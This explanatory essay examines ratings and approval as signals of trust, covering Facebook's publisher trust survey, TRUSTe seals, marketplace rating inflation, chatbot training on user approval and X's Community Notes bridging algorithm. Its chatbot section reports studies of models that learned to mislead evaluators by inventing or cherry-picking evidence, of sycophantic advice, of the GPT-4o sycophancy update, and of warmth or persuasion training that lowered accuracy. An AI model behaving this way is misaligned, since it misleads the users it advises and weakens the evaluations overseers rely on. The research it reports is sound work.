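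The experiment used a single survey to test whether individuals skew their answers on their own initiative. It could not show how publishers would respond, because no publisher knew about the survey. Nobody organised the raters, and they could not learn from earlier rounds which answers worked. Epstein and colleagues add that people might take their influence more seriously if the platform itself ran the survey.

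Inviting raters at random protects against some organised campaigns. In a tweet quoted by the marketing firm AdvertiseMint, Mosseri said that nobody could opt in to rating a publisher, and that Facebook sampled new people every day. If one user in 1,000 joined a campaign to give a site the top rating, these campaigners would supply 0.1% of the ratings in a random sample where everyone answered.

Not everyone answers, though, and Clemm warned that the most partisan people are the most likely to. If campaigners always respond and other users respond to one invitation in 20, campaigners supply about 2% of the ratings, too few to change the average much. But if only 3% of the other users recognise the site and Facebook discards the ratings of those who don't, campaigners supply about 40% of the remaining ratings. So the rule that made the crowd less accurate would also have made it much easier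 to game. Facebook's demand for varied reading habits would help only if the campaigners had similar reading habits.

### A seal that untrustworthy sites wanted

None of the websites in these surveys asked to be rated. Sites have to apply for a certificate, however, and this can attract less trustworthy sites. TRUSTe, an American organisation, certified websites' privacy practices for up to $7,999 a year and let the sites display its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether sites with the seal were safer than others.

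The safety data came from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman sat. Its software visited websites automatically. It entered a fresh email address into each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed whatever programs the site offered and scanned them for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular websites, the results were:

| | With TRUSTe seal | Without the seal |
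|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Edelman attributed this to adverse selection, which occurs when one side of a deal cannot see the other side's quality and the terms attract low quality in particular. Health insurance, for example, appeals most to people who expect to be ill. With the seal, it could work like this:

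1. Visitors cannot see what a site will do with their email addresses. A seal that reassures them brings in registrations, whether or not the site is honest.
2. A dishonest site may gain more than an honest one, because it has less of a good name to rely on and can make more money from each visitor it misleads.
3. Strict checks would keep dishonest sites out. But TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' accounts of their own practices, so getting the seal was about as easy for them as for anyone else.
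4. Dishonest sites therefore apply more often, and most of them get through.

By Bayes' rule, the seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones had it. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

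TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict, since its income came from the sites it certified. Between January 2003 and Edelman's study, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a site to change anything. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an early version of the study appeared, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. Edelman's figures could still be right, because a process can turn away some bad applicants and still admit too many. A better defence would be that SiteAdvisor tested things TRUSTe never promised. Giving an email address to Maxmoolah, a certified site, led to 485 emails a week for one tester, but the site's privacy policy allowed it to pass addresses on. Edelman replied to this kind of objection that visitors take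 a seal as a sign of good conduct in general. Certified sites might also have done worse because they had more features, and so more ways to fail the tests, but the study found that they were still less trustworthy when compared only with other sites that had sign-up forms or downloads.

The share of TRUSTe members that were untrustworthy, judged by their later behaviour, grew over time. It was zero among 28 members in January 1998, 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (These lists include members outside the popular sites in the table.) Edelman attributes this to visitors learning slowly, which let later members benefit for years from the good reputation that the respectable first members had given the seal.

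Stricter checks seem to have helped a rival seal from BBBOnLine, which required applicants to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, but there were too few sites for the difference from uncertified ones to be statistically significant. Checking took time, so applicants had to queue, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants. O'Neill's shop with the generous refund policy avoided this problem because nobody had to inspect it.

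### Ratings that rise without better work

Ratings can also become less informative when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online marketplace where employers hire people for remote work such as programming, then publicly rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

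To test whether ratings had risen because workers improved, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from employers' written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments became more positive, but much less than the stars did. By this estimate, more than half of the rise over six years was inflation, meaning that employers gave higher ratings without being more satisfied. Employers who called a job "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

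The researchers' explanation is that most employers inflate their ratings because they don't want to hurt the worker with a bad one, or because they fear the worker's complaints. As averages rise, four stars begins to look like a warning, so employers who would once have given four now give five. This makes anything less than five even more damaging.

The marketplace had meanwhile begun asking employers for a second, private rating, which it didn't show to the worker or to future employers. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave at least four stars in public. After ten months, the marketplace started publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches, so that workers generally couldn't tell who had given which score. The private ratings immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Employers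 apparently didn't want to harm the workers' prospects. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain the rise, since the employers remained anonymous.

This is unusually direct evidence for Goodhart's law, because the marketplace kept asking for the same rating and changed only its consequences. Epstein and colleagues also told raters that their answers would have consequences, but saw much less change. One likely reason is that employers have dealt personally with the workers they rate, and are more likely to feel sorry for them than readers are for a website. Filippas and colleagues likewise expect less inflation when people rate products or restaurants. Flattery and partisanship probably threaten a survey of randomly chosen readers more than kindness does.

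Inflated ratings can still be useful. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, ratings identify a seller's type with more than 95% probability. When nearly all ratings are good, a few bad ones are very informative. But buyers need to know what is normal. Filippas and colleagues cite figures showing that an eBay seller with 98.2% positive ratings is only at the tenth percentile. Sellers can also influence ratings through their prices. In the model of *Harvesting Ratings*, a low-quality newcomer charges low prices to collect good ratings, because buyers rate value for money and later buyers cannot tell whether good ratings came from low prices or high quality.

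### What became of Facebook's trust survey

Mosseri (2018) announced the survey as a way for Facebook to prioritise trustworthy publications. Facebook was still using it in September 2021, when it first published its rules for demoting content. One rule covered publishers that users broadly distrusted (Tobitt, 2021). Demoting distrusted publishers is closer to what Pennycook and Rand's results support than prioritising trusted ones.

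In March 2023 the company, by then called Meta, dropped the rule because it no longer used the signal, according to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. Meta did not say why it had stopped using the signal. It had given a reason for an earlier decision to stop favouring articles with named authors. An update to Brown and Levin's *Prioritizing Original News Reporting on Facebook* (2020) says that favouring them "did not have a significant effect on the news ecosystem". In July 2025 Meta removed fourteen more rules, including one against unoriginal news articles.

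A few days after the American election of November 2020, Facebook sharply increased the weight it gave to an internal measure of publisher quality called "news ecosystem quality". Traffic from Facebook to CNN, NPR and *The New York Times* rose, while traffic to partisan sites such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats fell, according to Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*. The change showed that such a score can affect what people see, but Facebook reversed it within weeks, before publishers had time to adapt.

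Showing readers ratings and letting them choose what to read seems to have less effect. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, randomly assigned some people to see labels in their social feeds and search results that rated the credibility of news sources. Browsing data from 968 participants showed no detectable change, on average, in how much low-quality news they read after three weeks. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* reports that credibility information did help people tell true posts from false ones in a simulated social network. The idea was that people would avoid sharing falsehoods to protect their own credibility, which isn't at stake when a label rates someone else's website.

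The most recent evidence on ranking comes from *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from 2016 to early 2025. It sorted the outlets by quality using professional ratings and fact-checks. Over the whole period, low-quality outlets averaged 2,924 reactions per post and high-quality ones 915, so a feed that rewarded reactions alone would have favoured the low-quality outlets. Reactions to news fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, and low-quality outlets lost the most. When Meta stopped demoting political content in January 2025, reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality outlets.

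These figures can't show how much the trust survey contributed. Talaga and colleagues counted 399 Facebook and Meta policy announcements between 2016 and 2025, and for much of that time the company was demoting news of every quality. Pennycook and Rand's two surveys and the later experiment had all confirmed before Facebook's survey ended that ordinary Americans can recognise fake news sites, and that finding does not depend on what Meta did with its survey. But the participants rated sites that were prominent around 2018, and Rand cautioned that the result might not hold in countries with less press freedom.

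## Users' trust and approval as a training signal for chatbots

People who rate a chatbot's answer often have only the answer to go on, whereas readers who rate a news site may have known its name for years. Many chatbot users asked because they did not know the subject. They can see whether the answer is clear, confident and polite, but checking whether it is right takes longer, and few people do it before rating the answer.

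Training on such ratings can raise approval in two ways. Suppose a chatbot is right half the time (the numbers are invented). Raters approve 90% of its right answers, but also 40% of its wrong ones, because they miss the errors. Its approval rate is then

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

To reach 80% approval by knowing more, the chatbot would have to be right 80% of the time. It would also reach 80% with no gain in accuracy if raters came to approve 70% of its wrong answers, but it would then be more trusted without being more trustworthy. The reward is the same in both cases, so training favours whichever change is easier to make.

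### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the second kind of change by comparing small language models before and after training on human feedback. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. An evaluator who could consult the story then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and a student with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators earned more when they judged correctly.

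The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. One used a general reward model built from users' preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and the other used a reward model built from people's judgements of arguments about such stories. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on about two simple tests of their own.

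| | Change in approval (percentage points) | Share of wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | Rose from 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | Rose from 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | Rose by 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed. After training, the question-answering models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

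Many researchers cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as proof that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the paper's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the question-answering models had little chance of being right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the software cut them off after fewer than 500. GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. When Chandna and his colleagues repeated the training, the model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter.

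They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the shortened stories can't fully explain the original result.

This rerun covered one of the three settings and involved no human evaluators. In the programming setting, the software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, says it would be somewhat surprising if such faults explained most of the effect in that setting. It also includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that companies with little computing power shorten texts too, and that a reward model that isn't shown the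 story simulates people who have no time to check a long document.

The reply is reasonable about the raters, who often can't check answers, but less convincing about the model, which had to argue about stories it mostly hadn't seen. The 2024 figures therefore show what training for approval does when the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't identify it. When both had the full story, the same kind of training made the model more accurate.

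Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general danger, but they distinguish between feedback from hired annotators, which the 2024 experiments were meant to represent, and feedback from a chatbot's own users, which they say has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial products. An annotator paid for correct judgements has no reason to prefer a pleasant answer to a right one, whereas a user asking about a quarrel with a sister does have a reason to prefer the pleasant answer.

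### Advice on who was in the wrong

Early research on sycophancy measured whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. But a model can also flatter people while contradicting them, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers that they did what was right for them. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues call this social sycophancy. They studied it in a 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, and added an experiment in the version that *Science* published in March 2026.

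Researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, for sycophancy, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one poster who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

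A model that chose sides at random would have sided with about half of these posters, so the 51% does not by itself prove a bias toward the user. Responses to about 3,000 ordinary requests for advice are better evidence. Human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models did so far more often.

Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates describe models that developers have since replaced. Newer models are also hard to compare by a single score, because the score depends on how the questions are framed. The UK AI Security Institute found that the type of input, its perspective and how certain the user claims to be all affect how sycophantic the answers are.

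The experiments tested what flattery does to the people who receive it. All the participants were Americans. In the first experiment, 804 of them imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts from the forum, then read a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. The second, with 801 participants, used the same replies but told some people that a human had written them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated difference between the flattering and the critical version, in points on each scale:

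| | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 1–7 | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 1–7 | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | 1–7 | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | 0–7 | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | 0–7 | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | 1–7 | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

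Performance trust combines ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the adviser seems. Moral trust combines six other ratings, including truthfulness, integrity and goodwill, the quality Baier thought trust relies on. The measure of willingness to repair a conflict combines agreement with three statements, such as "I should apologize for what happened".

In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified, whatever the user said. Because both verdicts were fixed in advance, neither chatbot deserved trust as a judge of the conflict, but participants put more trust in the one that agreed with them. In their written comments, they called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one.

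A half-point difference in trust is modest for any one person, but a developer comparing two versions of a chatbot on thousands of ratings would easily detect it, and the flattering version would score higher.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Without one, the experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. Participants may have trusted the critical chatbot less because it annoyed them, and criticism may have made them more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. This makes it harder to estimate how much harm flattery does, but it hardly matters for training, which favours the flattering answer over the critical one either way.

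Reported trust was also a poor guide to influence. In the second experiment, participants who thought a human had written the reply rated their moral trust in it 1.09 points higher than those who thought an AI had. But the flattering reply shifted both groups' judgements of the conflict by about the same amount. O'Neill observed that people go on relying on institutions they say they distrust, and the same seems to be true of chatbots. A warning label could therefore lower trust ratings without protecting users.

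### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

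A small change in weights can be enough to make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-up, while the flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9 (these numbers are also invented). If thumbs-up has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer wins by 1.04 to 0.88. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 1.15 to 1.10, despite its lower primary score.

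OpenAI gives several reasons why its tests missed the problem:

- Its standard evaluations, run before release, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat, and the results looked good. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems.
- It gave the update to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. This trial tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage.
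- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no number to set against the favourable ones.

The user trial could not be an independent check, because it used much the same measure as the training. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval or on tests of other abilities. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

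OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But the thumbs-up signal can't be the only source of sycophancy in these models. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update, and it produced the replies that wrongly cleared people of blame in their first two experiments.

### Training for warmth and for persuasion

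Developers can make a model more sycophantic without collecting any approval ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content or accuracy. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. They defined warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions, so it is one of the signs people use to judge trustworthiness.

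The warm models gave more wrong answers than the original models to questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, while the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

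Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge, and all five did on mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have noticed little wrong.

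Training for warmth may make models less accurate because people often avoid contradicting those they want to comfort. A model that has learned from human writing may have learned to associate warmth with reluctance to disagree, so training for one would also strengthen the other. Some human writers are both kind and frank, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training on such examples, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, might preserve both. When they instructed models to be warm instead of training them to be, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent.

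Persuasion experiments test more directly what happens when a score rewards changing people's minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue about political issues with 76,977 British adults. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

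With two open models, this raised the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The loss is small, but there was also little optimization, since the reward model only chose among replies that the chatbot would have produced anyway. Training models instead to imitate successful conversations from an earlier experiment raised accuracy by 4.9 points and had no detectable effect on persuasion.

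Instructions had a larger effect. Of eight strategies, giving people facts and evidence was the most persuasive. When instructed to do this, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. But only 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78%, so it made more than nine inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two.

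The false claims themselves did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models probably make false claims because they run out of true ones when they have to produce many supporting facts. Rewarding persuasion does not discourage this, because listeners can't tell which claims are false.

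### Whether users find out

All this might matter little for questions where users learn from experience. A chatbot that answers them badly loses users' trust, its ratings fall, and training on those ratings corrects it. For example, a program crashes, or a shop that the chatbot said was open turns out to be shut. The user soon sees the error and can trace it to the answer, since little else could explain it. Buyers on eBay can similarly see what they bought when they open the parcel, which helps explain why even inflated ratings there stay informative.

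Even when users discover that an answer was wrong, the correction may not reach the training data. Users who press thumbs-up usually do so when they read an answer, before acting on it. A programmer will probably complain in the same conversation when the code fails, but someone who took wrong advice about a pension may find out only twenty years later, if at all, and is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

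For many other questions, users never find out that an answer was false. A person who has read a false claim about immigration in a chat has no particular occasion to discover the truth. In a follow-up to one of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained a month later. The follow-up did not test whether people had found errors in what they had heard.

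Personal advice is harder still, because the outcome can seem to confirm bad advice. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that he has nothing to apologise for, so he doesn't apologise, and his friend stops calling. He can't see what would have happened if he had apologised, so he could conclude either that the chatbot was wrong or that his friend was as unreasonable as it had suggested. In the second case, he could come to trust the chatbot more.

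Users who judge chatbots by experience can come to trust the less accurate one more. Suppose one chatbot is wrong in 10% of its answers but so plausible that users notice only a tenth of its errors. Another is wrong in 4%, and users notice half of its errors because it shows its reasoning and admits doubt. Users then notice one error per 100 answers from the first chatbot and two from the second. If they rely on their own experience, they will trust the first more, although it makes two and a half times as many errors. Training for approval can widen this gap between trust and accuracy, because errors that users don't notice don't lower their approval.

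The GPT-4o update is the best evidence for the objection. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and within two days of the full release their reactions had helped show OpenAI that something was wrong. But the flattery was crude, and users could compare the update with the version they had used the week before. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study had no earlier version to compare. The flattering chatbot they used endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and they gave no sign of finding it less objective than the critical one.

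After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with answers whose faults show up over time, such as a business plan that fails within months. It would not help in the case of the man who lost his friend, because he may still be satisfied with the advice a year later.

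## How cross-partisan agreement is computed

Measures of cross-partisan agreement rely on bridging, which looks for approval from people who usually disagree, rather than counting every thumbs-up the same. If both supporters and opponents of a politician approve of a correction to that politician's post, party loyalty is unlikely to be the reason.

Community Notes, where X's users write corrections and rate one another's, began without bridging. Until February 2022, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said it was, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). But contributors choose which notes to rate, and they tend to favour notes by people on their own side. If 85 of a note's 100 raters come from one camp, that camp can get the note accepted by itself, however misleading it is. Raising the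 threshold would not solve the problem, because it would let an even smaller minority block a note. Under the 84% rule, 17 raters out of 100 can already do so.

Pennycook and Rand could give Democrats and Republicans equal weight because they knew their participants' politics. Community Notes doesn't collect that information from contributors, and some would presumably lie if asked. Its algorithm has to infer from the ratings alone who usually disagrees with whom.

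### The model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, adapted matrix factorization, a method that became famous through a Netflix competition to predict how viewers would rate films. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts each rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = global mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

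The global mean reflects how readily contributors in general call notes helpful. Each rater has a leniency score, which is high for people who rate nearly every note helpful. Every rater and every note also has a viewpoint score, which can be positive or negative. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoint scores raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The helpfulness score is the support for a note that the other terms don't explain.

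In an invented example, the global mean is 0.5, and a note has a helpfulness score of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.5. A rater with a leniency of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.6 has a predicted rating of 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 1.0. An equally lenient rater with a viewpoint of −0.6 has a predicted rating of 0.4.

A film service would use the product of the viewpoints to recommend films that suit each customer. Community Notes uses it to discount support that comes from a shared viewpoint. X then relies mainly on a note's helpfulness score to decide whether to show the note to everyone.

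The viewpoints have no preset meaning. The algorithm starts from arbitrary values and adjusts all the numbers together, in small steps, to bring the predictions closer to the actual ratings. Raters end up with similar viewpoints if they judge the same notes alike, and far apart if they keep disagreeing. Chance determines which camp gets the plus sign, because reversing every sign leaves the products unchanged.

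### Two notes compared

A simpler calculation shows why this favours agreement over popularity. Suppose the raters' viewpoints are already known and each is either −1 or +1. For each note, fit a straight line through its ratings:

rating = intercept + slope × rater's viewpoint

The intercept plays the part of the helpfulness score, and the slope that of the note's viewpoint.

| | Helpful ratings from raters at −1 | Helpful ratings from raters at +1 | Average rating | Slope | Intercept |
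|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The line for note A runs from 1 at one end to 0 at the other, so it crosses the middle at 0.5. The line for note B is flat at 0.6. Ranking by average rating would put A first, but ranking by intercept puts B first.

With only two viewpoints, equally far from zero, the intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates, regardless of each camp's size. If 800 more raters at −1 called note A helpful, its average rating would rise to almost 1, but its intercept would still be 0.5. Two more helpful ratings from the other camp would raise the intercept to 0.75.

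These figures leave out the global mean, the raters' leniency and the penalties that the real algorithm applies when fitting the model, so they can't be compared with the 0.40 helpfulness score a note needs before X shows it.

### Penalties and thresholds

The penalties matter most when only one camp has rated a note. Suppose every rater so far is at +1 and calls the note helpful. A line with an intercept of 1 and a slope of 0 fits these ratings perfectly, but so does one with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so the ratings can't show whether the note is good or merely partisan.

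To settle such cases, the algorithm minimises the prediction errors plus a charge for large numbers, a technique called regularization:

Σ(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (global mean² + leniencies² + helpfulness scores²) + 0.03 × (raters' viewpoints² + notes' viewpoints²)

The algorithm penalizes large helpfulness scores five times as heavily as large viewpoints. In the one-sided example, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty has a slope of 5/6 and an intercept of 1/6. With equal penalties, each would be 1/2. The algorithm thus attributes most one-sided support to viewpoint until raters on the other side also support the note. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they thought showing a bad note was worse than failing to show a good one.

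In this version, the algorithm labels a note "helpful" at a score of 0.40 or more and "not helpful" at −0.08 or less. Notes in between are labeled "needs more ratings". The algorithm ignores notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have rated fewer than ten notes. It fits the model twice, and after the first fit it removes raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with contributors whose own notes scored poorly. In the pilot data, this removed about half of the raters. The filter removes careless raters, but it also removes careful ones who often disagree with the result.

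X has since added separate models for particular topics and groups of raters, as well as defences against coordinated raters. It also now requires a note's viewpoint score to be within 0.5 of zero.

Few notes pass. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a paper written partly by X's own Community Notes team, give the status of all 1.85 million notes in the data from January 2025:

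| Status | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Helpful | 7.9% |
| Needs more ratings | 88.1% |
| Not helpful | 4.0% |

Few notes reached helpful status, even though contributors chose "helpful" in about 60% of their ratings. Some of the notes argue that a post needs no correction, and X never shows those. Among notes that called a post misleading, about 12% had reached helpful status by March 2025.

"Needs more ratings" covers two situations. A note that one camp supports and the other rejects can stay in this category however many people rate it. Other notes have too few raters, which was a bigger problem for notes in Greek than a lack of agreement. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that Greek notes received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and that X showed 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% overall. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek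 figure to 11.7%.

### From Birdwatch to other platforms

Keith Coleman, X's head of product for Community Notes, dates the idea to late 2019. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, he recalls that the pilot, called Birdwatch, started in January 2021 with 500 users. Notes appeared only on a separate website. The designers were so unsure what people would write that they discussed putting an animation of a burning dumpster at the top of the page.

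Jay Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, said the team could not simply add up votes because Twitter was going to publish both the code and the ratings. The team spent a long time on variants of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links pointing to them. After comparing several algorithms on the pilot's data, the team chose bridging.

One of these comparisons was a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. People who saw a misleading tweet with a note chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw it without a note. With a note chosen by the 84% rule, they were 22% less likely to agree. People also found the notes chosen by matrix factorization more helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

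The 41% is probably too high because the researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which is a case of regressional Goodhart. When they tested the chosen algorithm on new notes in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%. The different notes may explain some of the gap between the two results, and the second survey didn't include the old rule, so it can't show how much of the original advantage remained.

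Twitter switched to bridging on 28 February 2022. The programme became Community Notes that November, and X extended it worldwide over the next two years, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Other companies followed:

- Meta has ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with notes that need agreement from people who have previously disagreed. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, it was also beginning tests in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026.
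- TikTok (2025) announced a "bridge-based ranking system" for its own version, Footnotes, in April 2025. By the end of July, nearly 80,000 Americans had qualified as contributors, TikTok reported.
- Google has a similar system on YouTube.

Meta built its version on X's matrix factorization. But a submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) points out that neither Meta nor TikTok had published its algorithm or its contributors' ratings by late 2025. Almost everything researchers know about how bridging works in practice therefore comes from X.

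### Polis and the wider idea of bridging

Polis, an online tool for public consultations, computes agreement differently. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those of others. The software sorts the participants into groups that vote alike, then gives each statement a score that its developers call group-informed consensus. For each group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement, and it multiplies these probabilities together:

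group-informed consensus = product, over all groups, of (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate for a group with few votes close to one half. If the raters at −1 and +1 in the earlier example were two Polis groups, note A would score 9/10 × 1/4 = 0.225 and note B would score 4/7 × 4/7 = 0.33, so B would again rank higher.

But the two methods can disagree. Suppose all of one large group and 20% of another approve of a statement. The straight-line calculation gives that statement an intercept of 0.6, the same as a statement approved by 60% of each group. Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates, so the first statement scores about 0.20 and the second about 0.36. Multiplying makes it hard for high approval in one group to make up for low approval in another.

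Polis can also handle three or more camps that don't fall along a line. But it has to put every participant in exactly one group, including people whose views fall halfway between two. Wojcik and colleagues avoided this by giving each rater a position on a continuous scale. The product of the groups' approval rates also shrinks as groups are added, so 60% approval in each of five groups gives only about 0.08. Polis scores are therefore useful for ranking statements within one consultation but not for comparing different consultations.

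Both methods measure whether people on different sides approve of the same thing. The most general definition of bridging, which Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn gave in 2023, has a broader aim. It describes systems that increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, making room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. The definition depends on how a system affects relations between people, and it covers search engines, recommender systems and even citizens' assemblies.

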